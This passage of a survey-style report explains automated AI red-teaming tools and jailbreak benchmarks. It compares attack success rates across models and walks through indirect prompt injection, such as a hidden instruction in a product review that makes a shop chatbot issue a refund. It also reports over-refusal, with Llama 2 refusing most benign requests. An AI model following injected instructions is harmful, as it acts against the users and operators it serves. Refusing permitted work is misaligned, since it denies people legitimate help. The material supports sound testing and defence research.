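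The result shows that the loop can work from start to finish without a person writing the messages, but it provides very little evidence about deployed products. Lakera designed the game for people to win, and its early levels are easy. Scoring is also easier in the game because a password is either right or wrong, whereas a scorer assessing a chatbot's medical advice has to judge how harmful it is. Players have discussed the game widely online, so the attacker model's training data may have included solutions. Lakera also has no reason to suspend an account that keeps attacking the game, as the operator of a real product might.

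The other demonstration is Microsoft's exercise on a Copilot product, in which the team generated and scored several thousand prompts in hours. It is closer to ordinary work than Gandalf because the target was a real product. Microsoft tested only one category of harm, so the exercise shows how quickly PyRIT can cover a single category. The time saved also depends on the scorer's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 5% of 3,000 harmless replies, somebody would have to read 150 false alarms before the team could trust the results.

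Neither demonstration compares PyRIT with a skilled person given the same target and amount of time. That comparison would be the most useful test of what the automation adds.

### Lessons from more than 100 products

The best evidence on that question comes from Microsoft's red team, which uses PyRIT most. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 of the team's operations between 2021 and October 2024, and credit PyRIT with a major shift from fully manual probing to red teaming supported by automation. Microsoft was releasing too many AI products, with too many features, for the team to test everything by hand.

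According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, automation lets the team try many more attack strategies on each objective and find serious weaknesses sooner. It also lets them repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely a failure is, which is tedious by hand. As with the Copilot exercise, Microsoft is assessing its own tool and doesn't say how many weaknesses human testers had missed. Still, the team is frank about the limits and has no obvious reason to keep using a tool that doesn't help.

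The first limit is in judging the target's replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a language model works well as a judge for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content. It is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In several operations, the team had to bring in specialists because neither its own members nor a model could assess the risk.

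When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the later stages of training. The team doesn't know whether this holds for languages with less training data. A converter could translate the prompts for such a test, but it can't supply knowledge of what each culture considers harmful.

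Some operations did not simulate an attacker. In one, the team tested an image generator for gender bias using ordinary prompts that described people at work, such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying their gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the genders by hand. In others, testers played someone in distress, for example after a bereavement, in long conversations with chatbots. Microsoft is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the chatbots' replies.

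Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to get it. The loop in PyRIT's simplest attack tests for the second case. An attacker model could play a distressed user with suitable instructions, but someone would still have to decide which replies might hurt a person in that state.

Other weaknesses lie outside the conversation. In a video-processing application, the team found an outdated component that would have allowed a malicious file to reach internal systems. This is a familiar software flaw that prompting the model would not have exposed. In another operation, the team identified the application's internal functions, got the model to write a script that ran them, and used the script to extract private data. People wrote the prompts for that attack by hand, relying on their understanding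 of how the whole system fitted together.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based methods such as GCG, and sometimes better. They expect real attackers to prefer them because they need fewer resources. This supports PyRIT's emphasis on conversation. It also means a red team shouldn't assume that the most elaborate attack is the most realistic.

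Some developers now want to automate the scripting as well. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent, available through the security company Dreadnode's interface, that takes an objective in plain language, assembles and runs the attack, and writes the report. The paper contrasts this with PyRIT and garak, which an operator has to configure. The agent could save a red team a good deal of programming, but the operator still has to supply the objective. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise choosing it by working backwards from the harm that a particular product could do to its users.

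## Writing tests for one application or agent

A general test set contains no information about an application's purpose, its data or what its users may do. Suppose an online camping shop's support chatbot can look up orders. It should tell a customer when their tent will arrive, but giving that date to a different customer would be a breach of privacy. A list of harmful requests is unlikely to include a question about another customer's order, and no toxicity classifier would flag a delivery date.

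*LLM Vulnerabilities*, from the open-source testing library Giskard, explains that a language model's possible failures are hard to list in advance because the model accepts and produces such a wide range of text. Several tools therefore start from a description of the application and have a model write the tests.

### Promptfoo's method

Promptfoo, an open-source tool now part of OpenAI, calls this description the "purpose." Microsoft, in a guide to running Promptfoo from one of its products, suggests stating which data and actions are off limits to the user and which systems the agent can reach. For the shop's chatbot, the purpose would include the rules that customers may see only their own orders and that the chatbot may refund purchases up to 30 days old.

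Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes plugins, each of which uses the application's purpose to generate tests for one type of failure, such as hate speech, leaks of personal data or unauthorised access to records. By default, an attacker model writes five tests for each plugin. A tester can also write a custom policy, which is a rule in plain English, and generate tests for it. The developers recommend limiting each policy to one rule and naming any exceptions.

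A strategy then changes how a test reaches the target. Simple strategies encode the request, and more elaborate ones, such as Crescendo, spread it over a conversation. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, the adaptive strategies run the usual attack loop, in which the attacker model builds on earlier attempts. Finally, a language model called the grader compares each reply with the purpose and the plugin's criteria, and passes or fails it.

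These are three invented tests for the shop:

| Requirement | Kind of test | What the chatbot replied | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never reveal another customer's order | A logged-in customer asks about a neighbour's parcel | It gave the delivery date and the street | Fail |
| No refund after 30 days without a manager's code | A customer with a 45-day-old order asks for an exception over several messages | It declined and explained how to reach a manager | Pass |
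| No refund after 30 days without a manager's code | The same request in German | It agreed to a refund as a gesture of goodwill | Fail |

The first test has to run in a particular customer's session, and the verdict would change if the person asking were a staff member with access to all orders. Promptfoo handles this with contexts, which each have their own purpose and session data. It generates and grades a separate set of tests for each context.

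The attacker model and the grader both work from the purpose, so an omission affects both. If the tester doesn't mention that the chatbot can change delivery addresses, the attacker model has little reason to try it, and the grader may pass a reply in which the chatbot redirects a customer's parcel to a stranger. The tester can correct the grader with written guidance or sample replies marked pass or fail, but only for problems someone has noticed.

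By default, Promptfoo generates attacks with an OpenAI model or its own remote service. A team can generate them on its own machines instead, but the developers warn that most local models produce low-quality attacks. They also warn that some providers, including Anthropic, may disable an account that generates harmful test cases.

### Blocking a release

A team can add the tests to the automated checks it runs before releasing software, and block the release if a test fails. In *Promptfoo vs Garak*, Promptfoo co-founder Ian Webster writes that teams often run a small subset on every proposed code change and the full scan every night.

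Rubinlake's advice against automatic blocking with PyRIT applies here too. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of acceptable replies, a run of 200 tests on a faultless chatbot has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. The shop might do better to block only on failures of its most serious policies, which Promptfoo lets it mark as critical, and have somebody review the other failures.

Promptfoo has separate commands for generating and running tests, so the shop can generate a set once and reuse it for regression checks. Its Retry strategy adds tests that the application failed in the past.

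Webster presents garak as a library of known exploits for single replies, and Promptfoo as the tool for finding weaknesses unique to an application. He is describing a competitor, and part of his comparison is out of date because garak has since added probes for agents and long conversations. Promptfoo also includes stored material, such as HarmBench's harmful requests and a set of well-known jailbreak templates. The main difference is that a default garak scan needs only a target, whereas the quality of Promptfoo's tailored tests depends on the purpose the tester supplies.

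### Giskard and DeepTeam

In the 2024 version of Giskard that Brokman and colleagues examined, most tests had an extra step between the description and the attack. The tool started with a list of requirements, or rules the application should follow. Some lists came with the tool, and a model wrote others to suit the type of attack. A second model then wrote attacks meant to make the application break these rules, and the judge assessed the replies against the same list.

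An explicit list is useful because somebody at the shop can check it and easily spot gaps, such as rules that cover discounts but not refunds. With Promptfoo's custom policies, a person writes the rules. A model can write them faster and may include some that nobody had thought to write down, but it has no information about the 30-day limit unless the description mentions it.

Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities* describes the current version, which goes straight from the description to attack scenarios. The developers' example is a bank's support agent that must refuse to give investment advice and never disclose another customer's data. They say that naming these limits in the description makes the scan attack them. But only three of the seven built-in attack generators have a model write the scenarios. The other four use stored datasets, so a fair amount of the scan would be similar for a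 bank and a camping shop.

Giskard's developers warn that "a clean run is not a certificate", and they advise saving the first set of tests for later comparisons.

There is little evidence on whether tailored tests find more failures than stored ones. When Brokman and colleagues ran four tools, the ones that relied mainly on stored attacks reported higher success rates than Giskard and PyRIT. But the targets were all general-purpose models, with no refund rules or customer records to protect. A better experiment would run both kinds of tool on one real application and count the serious failures each finds.

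DeepTeam is another open-source Python package for red teaming models and agents. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists DeepTeam's latest release as version 1.0.9, from November 2025, although the developers were still changing the code in October 2026.

### When the target is an agent

In the shop's tests, the user was the attacker. An agent with tools is also open to indirect prompt injection, where the attack arrives in an email, web page or review that the agent reads. The user is innocent and may never see the attacker's text. PyRIT simulates this kind of attack with two targets.

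Suppose the shop's chatbot can read product reviews, and somebody posts a review with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. When a customer asks which tents cope well with rain, the chatbot gives a sensible summary of the reviews but also refunds the attacker's order. A grader that checks only the reply would pass it, although the shop has lost money. The same grader would report a successful attack if the chatbot announced a refund but never issued it. The false promise is still a fault, but the shop would fix it differently.

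A test of an agent therefore has to check what the agent did. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* suggests recording the agent's internal steps during an attack, or testing one component at a time, such as the code that selects a tool. It also recommends permission systems that don't depend on a language model. If the shop's payment system rejects every refund after 30 days without a valid code, an attacker who persuades the chatbot to approve one still won't receive it.

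### The design of AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a research framework that tests agents against indirect prompt injection and checks the results of their actions. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments with 74 tools between them and filled each with invented data. Every environment has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a list of injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The framework pairs each user task with each injection task in the same environment:

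| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages and web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

For each pair, the framework puts the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read while doing the user's task, for example in the bill. After the agent finishes, one short program checks whether it paid the bill, and another checks whether money reached the attacker. Both programs can compare the state of the environment before and after the run.

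Debenedetti and colleagues report three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but its benign utility would also be zero.

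The developers avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr add in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) that checks on the environment distinguish working attacks from hallucinated tool calls.

These checks can still give misleading results. One injection task in the travel environment succeeds only if the agent both books an expensive hotel and emails the user's personal information to the attacker. The attack never succeeded against GPT-4o in 2024, but Debenedetti and colleagues note that the agent often did one of the two. The check counts a leak without the booking as a failed attack, even though the leak alone would be serious.

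*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports faults in the measures of usefulness. In some tests, the attacker's text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could have completed the user's task. Another test required a colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the correct message plus an extra one failed. Repairing such faults raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 72%.

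### What AgentDojo's results show now

In 2024, every model that Debenedetti and colleagues tested solved less than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. In one simple defence, the agent chose its tools before reading any untrusted data, which cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. This can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attacker's, as it did in 17% of the task pairs.

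Newer models largely resist the attack that comes with AgentDojo. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the attack failed on all 20 banking pairs against each of two current models. A low success rate on such models is therefore little evidence that a defence works, because the attack rarely succeeds even without one.

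Ma and colleagues therefore built a version in which a language model rewrites the attack up to six times, given only how often earlier versions succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard, a classifier that filters what the agent reads, stopped every stored attack but let through 28% of the rewritten ones. The more recent Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more resistant. With a defence called DRIFT, the attack success rate rose only from 0.3% for stored attacks to 1.5% for rewritten ones.

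GPT-5 also resisted most attacks. Hofer and colleagues adapted TAP to AgentDojo and tried it on 80 pairs of tasks. A judge model scored each attempt from 1 to 10 to guide the search, and checks on the environment determined whether the attack succeeded. They report a success rate against GPT-5 of about 5% for one attempt and 30% for four independent attempts. Four attempts at 5% each can't give a combined rate above 20%, so the two figures must come from different averages or generous rounding. The single-attempt rate still understates the risk from an attacker who can post several reviews. The researchers also found that attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, unlike the GCG strings that worked on commercial chatbots in 2023.

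Results from a public competition also suggest that the problem remains. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), the security company Gray Swan collected 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Defences can do more harm than good. In *CT0* (2026), one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. The two guards would look similar if the tests measured only attack success. In *aiAuthZ*, a strict list of permitted actions blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient and reduced usefulness from 100% to 80%, on models that had already resisted every attack.

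The wording of the user's request also greatly affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues distinguished requests that specify the action from open-ended ones that leave it to whatever the agent reads, such as doing everything on a to-do list. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, AgentDojo's stored attack succeeded in 87.5% of the open-ended cases, but in 63.9% and 43.3% for two more precise kinds of request. The shop's chatbot is therefore probably safer when answering questions about tents than when told by staff to deal with the support inbox, even with the same model.

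To test its own chatbot, the shop could copy AgentDojo's design. It could pair each of twelve common customer requests with each of five attacker goals, then run the 60 pairs on a copy of its order system with invented customers. It would judge each run by checking the refund records. The main work is writing the tasks and checks, which Debenedetti and colleagues did by hand and would like to automate. The shop would also need separate tests if its chatbot remembers earlier conversations. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that AgentDojo covers attacks within one session, not instructions that an agent stores and follows later. Promptfoo has a plugin for testing attacks that use stored instructions.

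### Scanning the software around the model

An attacker may not need to talk to the agent at all if the software around it has a flaw, like the outdated component that Microsoft's red team found in a video application. AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source tool from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, looks for flaws of this kind as well as testing the model. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, divide the possible points of attack into four layers and argue that each requires a different method:

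| Layer | Example of a flaw | How AI-Infra-Guard looks for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | A model server that accepts requests from anyone | Fixed rules about known programs and their flaws |
| Tools and protocols | Tool code that lets an attacker run commands | A language model audits the code or the running tool |
| Agent behaviour | An agent that reveals its private instructions | An attacker model holds conversations with the agent |
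| Model | A model that answers an encoded harmful request | At least 26 attack methods, applied to 16 datasets and judged by a model |

For the infrastructure layer, the tool identifies a program from its responses and compares its version with more than 1,400 rules covering at least 75 components. Ordinary security scanners often lack entries for such new software and can misread its version numbers, since some projects use build labels such as b7824 instead of the usual sequence. The rules give the same result every time, but they only cover known flaws. A version match also doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit the flaw, so Yang and colleagues separate verified findings from those based on a version or an inference.

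The second layer includes servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. Each tool has a plain-language description, which the agent's model reads and tends to trust. Someone who controls the description can therefore steer the agent without sending it a message. Fixed rules would miss most malicious descriptions, so AI-Infra-Guard has a language model read the descriptions along with the code. Hidden instructions could steer that model too, so the developers designed the audit to treat everything the model reads as untrusted.

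The tool runs a similar audit on skills, which are packages that give an agent new abilities. In April 2026, Tencent Zhuque Lab reported using it to scan more than 50,000 skills on ClawHub, a site where users of the agent OpenClaw can find them. A shop that installs one of these skills adds a stranger's instructions to its chatbot, and its earlier tests did not cover the agent its customers now use.

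## Running many attacks on many models under fixed conditions

A researcher who wants to show that a new attack beats older ones has to test them all on the same behaviours and models, and score the results with the same judge. A company testing its own chatbot can use whatever prompts and judge suit it.

Early papers rarely used the same evaluation set-up. Mazeika and colleagues found nine different set-ups in their survey. PAIR and TAP shared one, but GPTFuzzer used one that no other surveyed paper used. Readers could therefore compare the results of PAIR and TAP with each other, but not with GPTFuzzer's.

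Mazeika and colleagues found that success rates moved by up to 30% when they varied the number of tokens that the target generates before the judge reads its reply. They used the keyword judges of earlier papers, which typically search for refusal phrases and count a success if they find none. Suppose the library's chatbot opens with a few sentences about the setting of *The Lighthouse Ledger* and only then declines to give away the ending. If a test cuts the reply off after 30 tokens, the judge finds no refusal and records a success, but it would record a failure if it read the full reply. Papers that used different lengths therefore reported success rates that were not comparable.

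HarmBench fixes the output length at 512 tokens and replaces the keyword judge with a trained classifier. The next section discusses the classifier's accuracy.

### HarmBench's behaviours

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours of four types:

| Type | Number | What the target receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 200 | A short harmful request |
| Copyright | 100 | A request to reproduce protected text |
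| Contextual | 100 | A request with background material that it refers to |
| Multimodal | 110 | A request about an image |

Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide to write the behaviours by hand. They dropped or altered requests that many people would make for good reasons. For example, encryption functions are useful for ransomware but also for ordinary security software, so a model that helps write them has not clearly failed.

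The contextual behaviours address another weakness of older test sets, where a search engine could often supply the same information. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 random behaviours from each of three sets. The search succeeded for 50% of those from AdvBench, the set published with GCG, 55% of those from another older set, and none of HarmBench's contextual behaviours. With only 20 behaviours sampled, the true rate for the contextual set could plausibly be as high as about 14%, but the difference from AdvBench is too large to be chance.

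HarmBench also divides its behaviours into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. Developers may tune an attack or a defence on the validation set, but not on the test set or on close paraphrases of it. The rule depends on developers' honesty, because anyone can download both sets.

### The pipeline and the 2024 comparison

In a HarmBench run, the attack method generates test cases for each behaviour, the target model answers them, and a classifier judges whether each reply exhibits the behaviour. For copyright behaviours, the classifier instead compares hashes (short digital fingerprints) to check whether the reply contains the protected text. Because these steps are separate, a researcher can send the same test cases to many targets or re-evaluate old replies with a better classifier.

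The classifier counts a clear attempt to comply as a success, even if the request is for malware and the target writes a program that doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to separate a model's safeguards from its ability, since otherwise a weak model would look safe because it writes bad code. The success rate therefore measures how often a model is willing to help, but is a poor guide to how much harm that help could do.

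The comparison covered 33 models, 24 open and 9 closed. The 18 methods included a baseline that sends the harmful request with no attack, which shows how much the attacks add. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. Testing a new defence against only two or three attacks can therefore miss the one that breaks it.

The researchers also found no link between size and robustness within six model families, whose models ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier work had suggested that larger models were harder to attack. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size. Copyright was an exception, as attacks succeeded more often on the largest models, probably because smaller ones can't reproduce long passages from memory.

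Attack success rates were higher on contextual behaviours than on standard ones, even though the contextual ones are harder to answer with a search engine. Rates were lower on copyright behaviours, partly because the judge was stricter.

### Training a model against a live attack

A harness can also help build a defence. Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) with HarmBench. R2D2 trains a model on GCG attacks while GCG is still improving them.

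Because GCG is slow, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and mostly reuses them instead of starting from scratch. In each round it draws eight prompts, uses GCG to improve them a little against the current version of the model, and then trains the model on the results. Every 50 rounds it replaces a fifth of the pool so that the attacks don't become too similar. Over 500 rounds the model trains on 4,000 improved prompts. At 20 minutes each, computing them all from scratch would have taken eight A100 chips about a week, whereas all of R2D2's training took 16 hours on the same hardware.

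The training adds up three losses, or penalties that the model learns to reduce. For an attack prompt *x*, let *t* be the compliant opening that GCG is trying to produce and *r* a fixed refusal. Then

L(away) = −log(1 − *p*(*t* | *x*))

L(toward) = −log *p*(*r* | *x*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each reply. If the model gives the compliant opening a probability of 0.9, the first penalty is about 2.3, and at 0.1 it falls to about 0.1. The second penalty falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The third comes from ordinary conversations and keeps the model useful.

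GCG succeeded against the R2D2-trained model in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B, the most robust of the other open models. Averaged across all the attacks, however, success rates were lower against both Llama models than against the R2D2 model. The training helped less against PAIR and TAP, whose prompts are ordinary sentences, unlike GCG's strings. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that such training may need to include several kinds of attack.

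The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, and a comparable model without R2D2 training scored 6.5. The researchers describe general performance as preserved, which seems slightly overstated. HarmBench can't measure how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness, because it tests only harmful behaviours.

### JailbreakBench's benign requests and artifacts

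*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful behaviours with a benign request on the same topic. One harmful behaviour, setting up a fake charity, is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. About 55% of the harmful behaviours are new, and the rest come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition.

Llama 2 was the most robust model family in HarmBench, but its 7B version also refused more than 60% of the benign requests. Vicuna, which is much easier to attack, refused 9%. Chao and colleagues admit that some of the benign requests are borderline, so 60% may overstate the problem. Still, part of Llama 2's good result seems to come from refusing anything that sounds suspicious.

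JailbreakBench also publishes each attack's prompts, settings and query count, along with the target's replies and the judge's verdicts. In JailbreakBench's tests, GCG used an average of 256,000 queries per behaviour. With the saved prompts, other researchers can test a new defence against GCG without repeating that search, and anyone who doubts a verdict can read the reply. HarmBench had also released its attack prompts, in late February 2024. A later section covers the ethical arguments over releasing such material.

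Each submission to JailbreakBench includes a threat model defining the attacker's access. A white-box attacker can use the model's weights, a black-box attacker can only send prompts and read replies, and a transfer attacker develops prompts on one model and uses them on another. A public leaderboard lists attacks and defences with their success rates and links to their artifacts.

JailbreakBench's rules cover less than HarmBench's. They standardise the behaviours, targets, judge and defences, but leave the attack code to whoever submits the attack. Chao and colleagues reason that a proper test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, and that attacks on different defences may need different code. Standard attack code would make comparisons more consistent but would also make many defences look better than they are.

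The two harnesses also differ in their fixed conditions:

| Condition | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful behaviours | 510 | 100 |
| Benign counterparts | None | 100 |
| Length of reply | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
| Judge | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, with hashes for copyright | Llama 3 70B with written instructions |
| Attack code | Shared | Left to each submitter |

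Success rates from the two projects are therefore not comparable, even for the same attack on the same model. Each project solved the problem of incompatible set-ups only for its own users.

### The attack that Llama 2 did not resist

Chao and colleagues started the leaderboard with four attacks. These are their success rates on undefended models:

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
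| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| A popular template from a public website | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-written prompt with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

The first three attacks in the table rarely succeeded against Llama 2, but the fourth succeeded 90% of the time. It combines a carefully written prompt with random changes to a string at the prompt's end. Chao and colleagues report that this attack needed an average of only two queries on Vicuna, but they don't count the queries used to prepare the prompt and its starting string.

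Chao and colleagues then sent the same prompts to defended models. A perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable, cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 3% because GCG's strings are mostly gibberish. It had no effect on PAIR, which stayed at 69%. The strongest of the main defences, Erase-and-Check, reduced PAIR to 0% on Vicuna but still let through 24% of the random-search prompts. Nobody had adapted any of these attacks to the defences, so they treat the figures as lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve.

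### EasyJailbreak and Inspect

Researchers who want to build new attacks as well as run old ones need a more flexible framework. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes EasyJailbreak as a framework with four types of components. A selector picks promising prompts from a pool, a mutator changes them, a constraint discards those that fail some condition, and an evaluator judges the results. Many published attacks combine these components. For example, GPTFuzzer relies mainly on selecting and mutating, and the pruning in TAP is a constraint.

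Zhou and colleagues tested 11 attacks on 10 models and found an average success rate of 60%. The average was 57% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 33% for GPT-4. These averages are hard to interpret because they depend on which attacks were chosen. Adding five weak attacks would have made every model look safer, even though an attacker would have ignored those attacks.

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluating language models and is not specific to jailbreaks. Its documentation describes its main parts as datasets, solvers and scorers. For a jailbreak test, the dataset would hold the behaviours, the solver would run the attack and collect the target's reply, and the scorer would be the judge. The framework supports tools and multi-turn conversations, and other Python packages can add new components.

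A general host such as Inspect lets a team measure a model's safeguards and its abilities with the same code and read both sets of results in the same log viewer. This helps the team judge whether the model could have done any harm when an attack succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute made Inspect public in May 2024 and, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, uses it for many of its own tests of leading models. The institute also lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations. But Inspect fixes very few test conditions by itself, so two teams that use it can still choose different behaviours, judges and reply lengths.

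### OpenRT

The largest recent comparison comes from OpenRT, a harness that Shanghai AI Laboratory released in January 2026. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 37 attacks, about twice as many as HarmBench has. These attacks include most of the familiar algorithms, attacks through images, and attacks in which several models plan together. Testers set up experiments in a configuration file instead of writing code.

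A program that ran the attacks one at a time would spend most of its time waiting for replies from hosted models. OpenRT therefore runs them asynchronously, so other attacks continue while one waits for a reply. The experiment ran 25 attacks on each target at once. AI45Lab, the group behind OpenRT, says the asynchronous approach is 30 times faster than running attacks one after another.

If an attack crashes, the engine logs the error, records the attempt as a failed attack and moves on. This is convenient in a long run, but it can make the target look safer than it is. A connection that keeps dropping would lower the attack success rate just as a good safeguard would, and only the error log would show the difference.

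### OpenRT's results on 20 models

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them from 2025, on HarmBench's standard behaviours. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the attacks, and GPT-4o-mini judged the replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a success. They ran 35 attacks on the ten models that accept images and 26 on the ten text models, excluding the two attacks that need a model's weights. With 200 behaviours per attack, that comes to 122,000 combinations of behaviour, attack and model.

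The table shows the results for five of the algorithms that recur across the tools and for the two strongest newcomers, X-Teaming and EvoSynth, which both use several models working together:

| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 1.5% | 22.5% | 3.0% | 44.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 11.0% | 0.0% | 51.0% | 9.5% | 96.5% |
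| PAIR | 38.5% | 13.0% | 74.5% | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| TAP | 11.0% | 8.0% | 49.5% | 52.5% | 80.5% |
| Crescendo | 32.5% | 9.0% | 47.0% | 12.0% | 59.0% |
| X-Teaming | 75.5% | 47.5% | 86.5% | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| EvoSynth | 99.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of about 49% for the whole experiment. Averages for single models range from 13.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with GPT-5.2 at 22.9%. These averages don't all cover the same attacks, because the researchers didn't test DeepSeek-V3.2 on the ones that use images. The three models keep the same order on the 26 text attacks alone, where Claude Haiku 4.5 averages 11.4%, GPT-5.2 25.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2 72.5%.

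Success rates vary widely around the average. Eleven of the 35 attacks never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but one image attack succeeded 75% of the time, and that is the one that matters to an attacker who can try several methods. Mousetrap, an attack that hides the request inside a logic puzzle, succeeded in 97.5% of cases against GPT-5.2 and in none against Claude Haiku 4.5. HarmBench's finding that every model has some weak spot still seems to hold after two years of better safeguards.

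Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed-template attacks are becoming less effective, while attacks that adapt to the target's replies dominate. This is true of the best-defended models but not of all models. A set of templates from 2023 still succeeded on 98.5% of behaviours against Mistral Large 3 and 95.5% against DeepSeek-V3.2.

The attack rankings may partly reflect how well each attack was implemented and run. EvoSynth, which reached 100% on 18 of the 20 models, is the work of many of the same researchers who built OpenRT. They know how to run it well and may have taken less care with the other attacks. TAP extends PAIR, yet it did worse than PAIR on 17 of the 20 models. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies as it runs, succeeded in 83.5% of cases against Mistral Large 3 but never against Llama 4 Scout, although PAIR succeeded against Scout 89.5% of the time. This could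 be due to a real difference between the models or a fault in the code. A later section covers how closely shared versions of attacks match the originals.

OpenRT also records how many calls and tokens each attack uses. Against GPT-5.2, GPTFuzzer used 9,705 calls and 9.4 million tokens for a success rate of 11%, while some methods used fewer than 200,000 tokens. OpenRT also measures how varied an attack's successful prompts are. EvoSynth and Mousetrap both almost always worked on GPT-5.2, but EvoSynth's prompts varied widely while Mousetrap's were much alike. Defenders can probably fix many versions of one trick more easily than many different tricks.

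### Which harnesses still receive updates

Inspect is the best maintained. The UK AI Security Institute released *inspect-ai 0.3.224* on 20 May 2026. A London non-profit has taken over Inspect Evals, the associated collection of tests. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, only approved contributors may now change the collection's code, but anyone can add a listing that points to their own evaluation. OpenRT is also growing. SourcePulse's *OpenRT by AI45Lab*, a listing from some months after the release, puts the number of attacks at more than 40.

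The two harnesses from early 2024 have changed much less. In March 2025, a LessWrong user, racinkc1 (2025), wrote in *Expanding HarmBench* that the Center for AI Safety was not planning a follow-up but was happy for others to extend the work. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, lists version 1.0.0 from 2024 as the latest release in its entry *JailbreakBench*, and in August 2025 it still gave 4 April as the date of the last change to the code. Submissions to the JailbreakBench leaderboard must include attacks on Vicuna and Llama 2, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are optional, so a new attack can rank highly without being tested on a current model.

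Researchers still use the older test sets. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) measures safety with AdvBench, from 2023. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) uses 240 of HarmBench's behaviours with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and leaves out the copyright behaviours because even the well-trained models in the experiment did badly on them. Both choices are reasonable for the study's purpose, but they depart from HarmBench's fixed conditions, so the study's harm rates are not HarmBench scores in the original sense.

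### How a public benchmark ages

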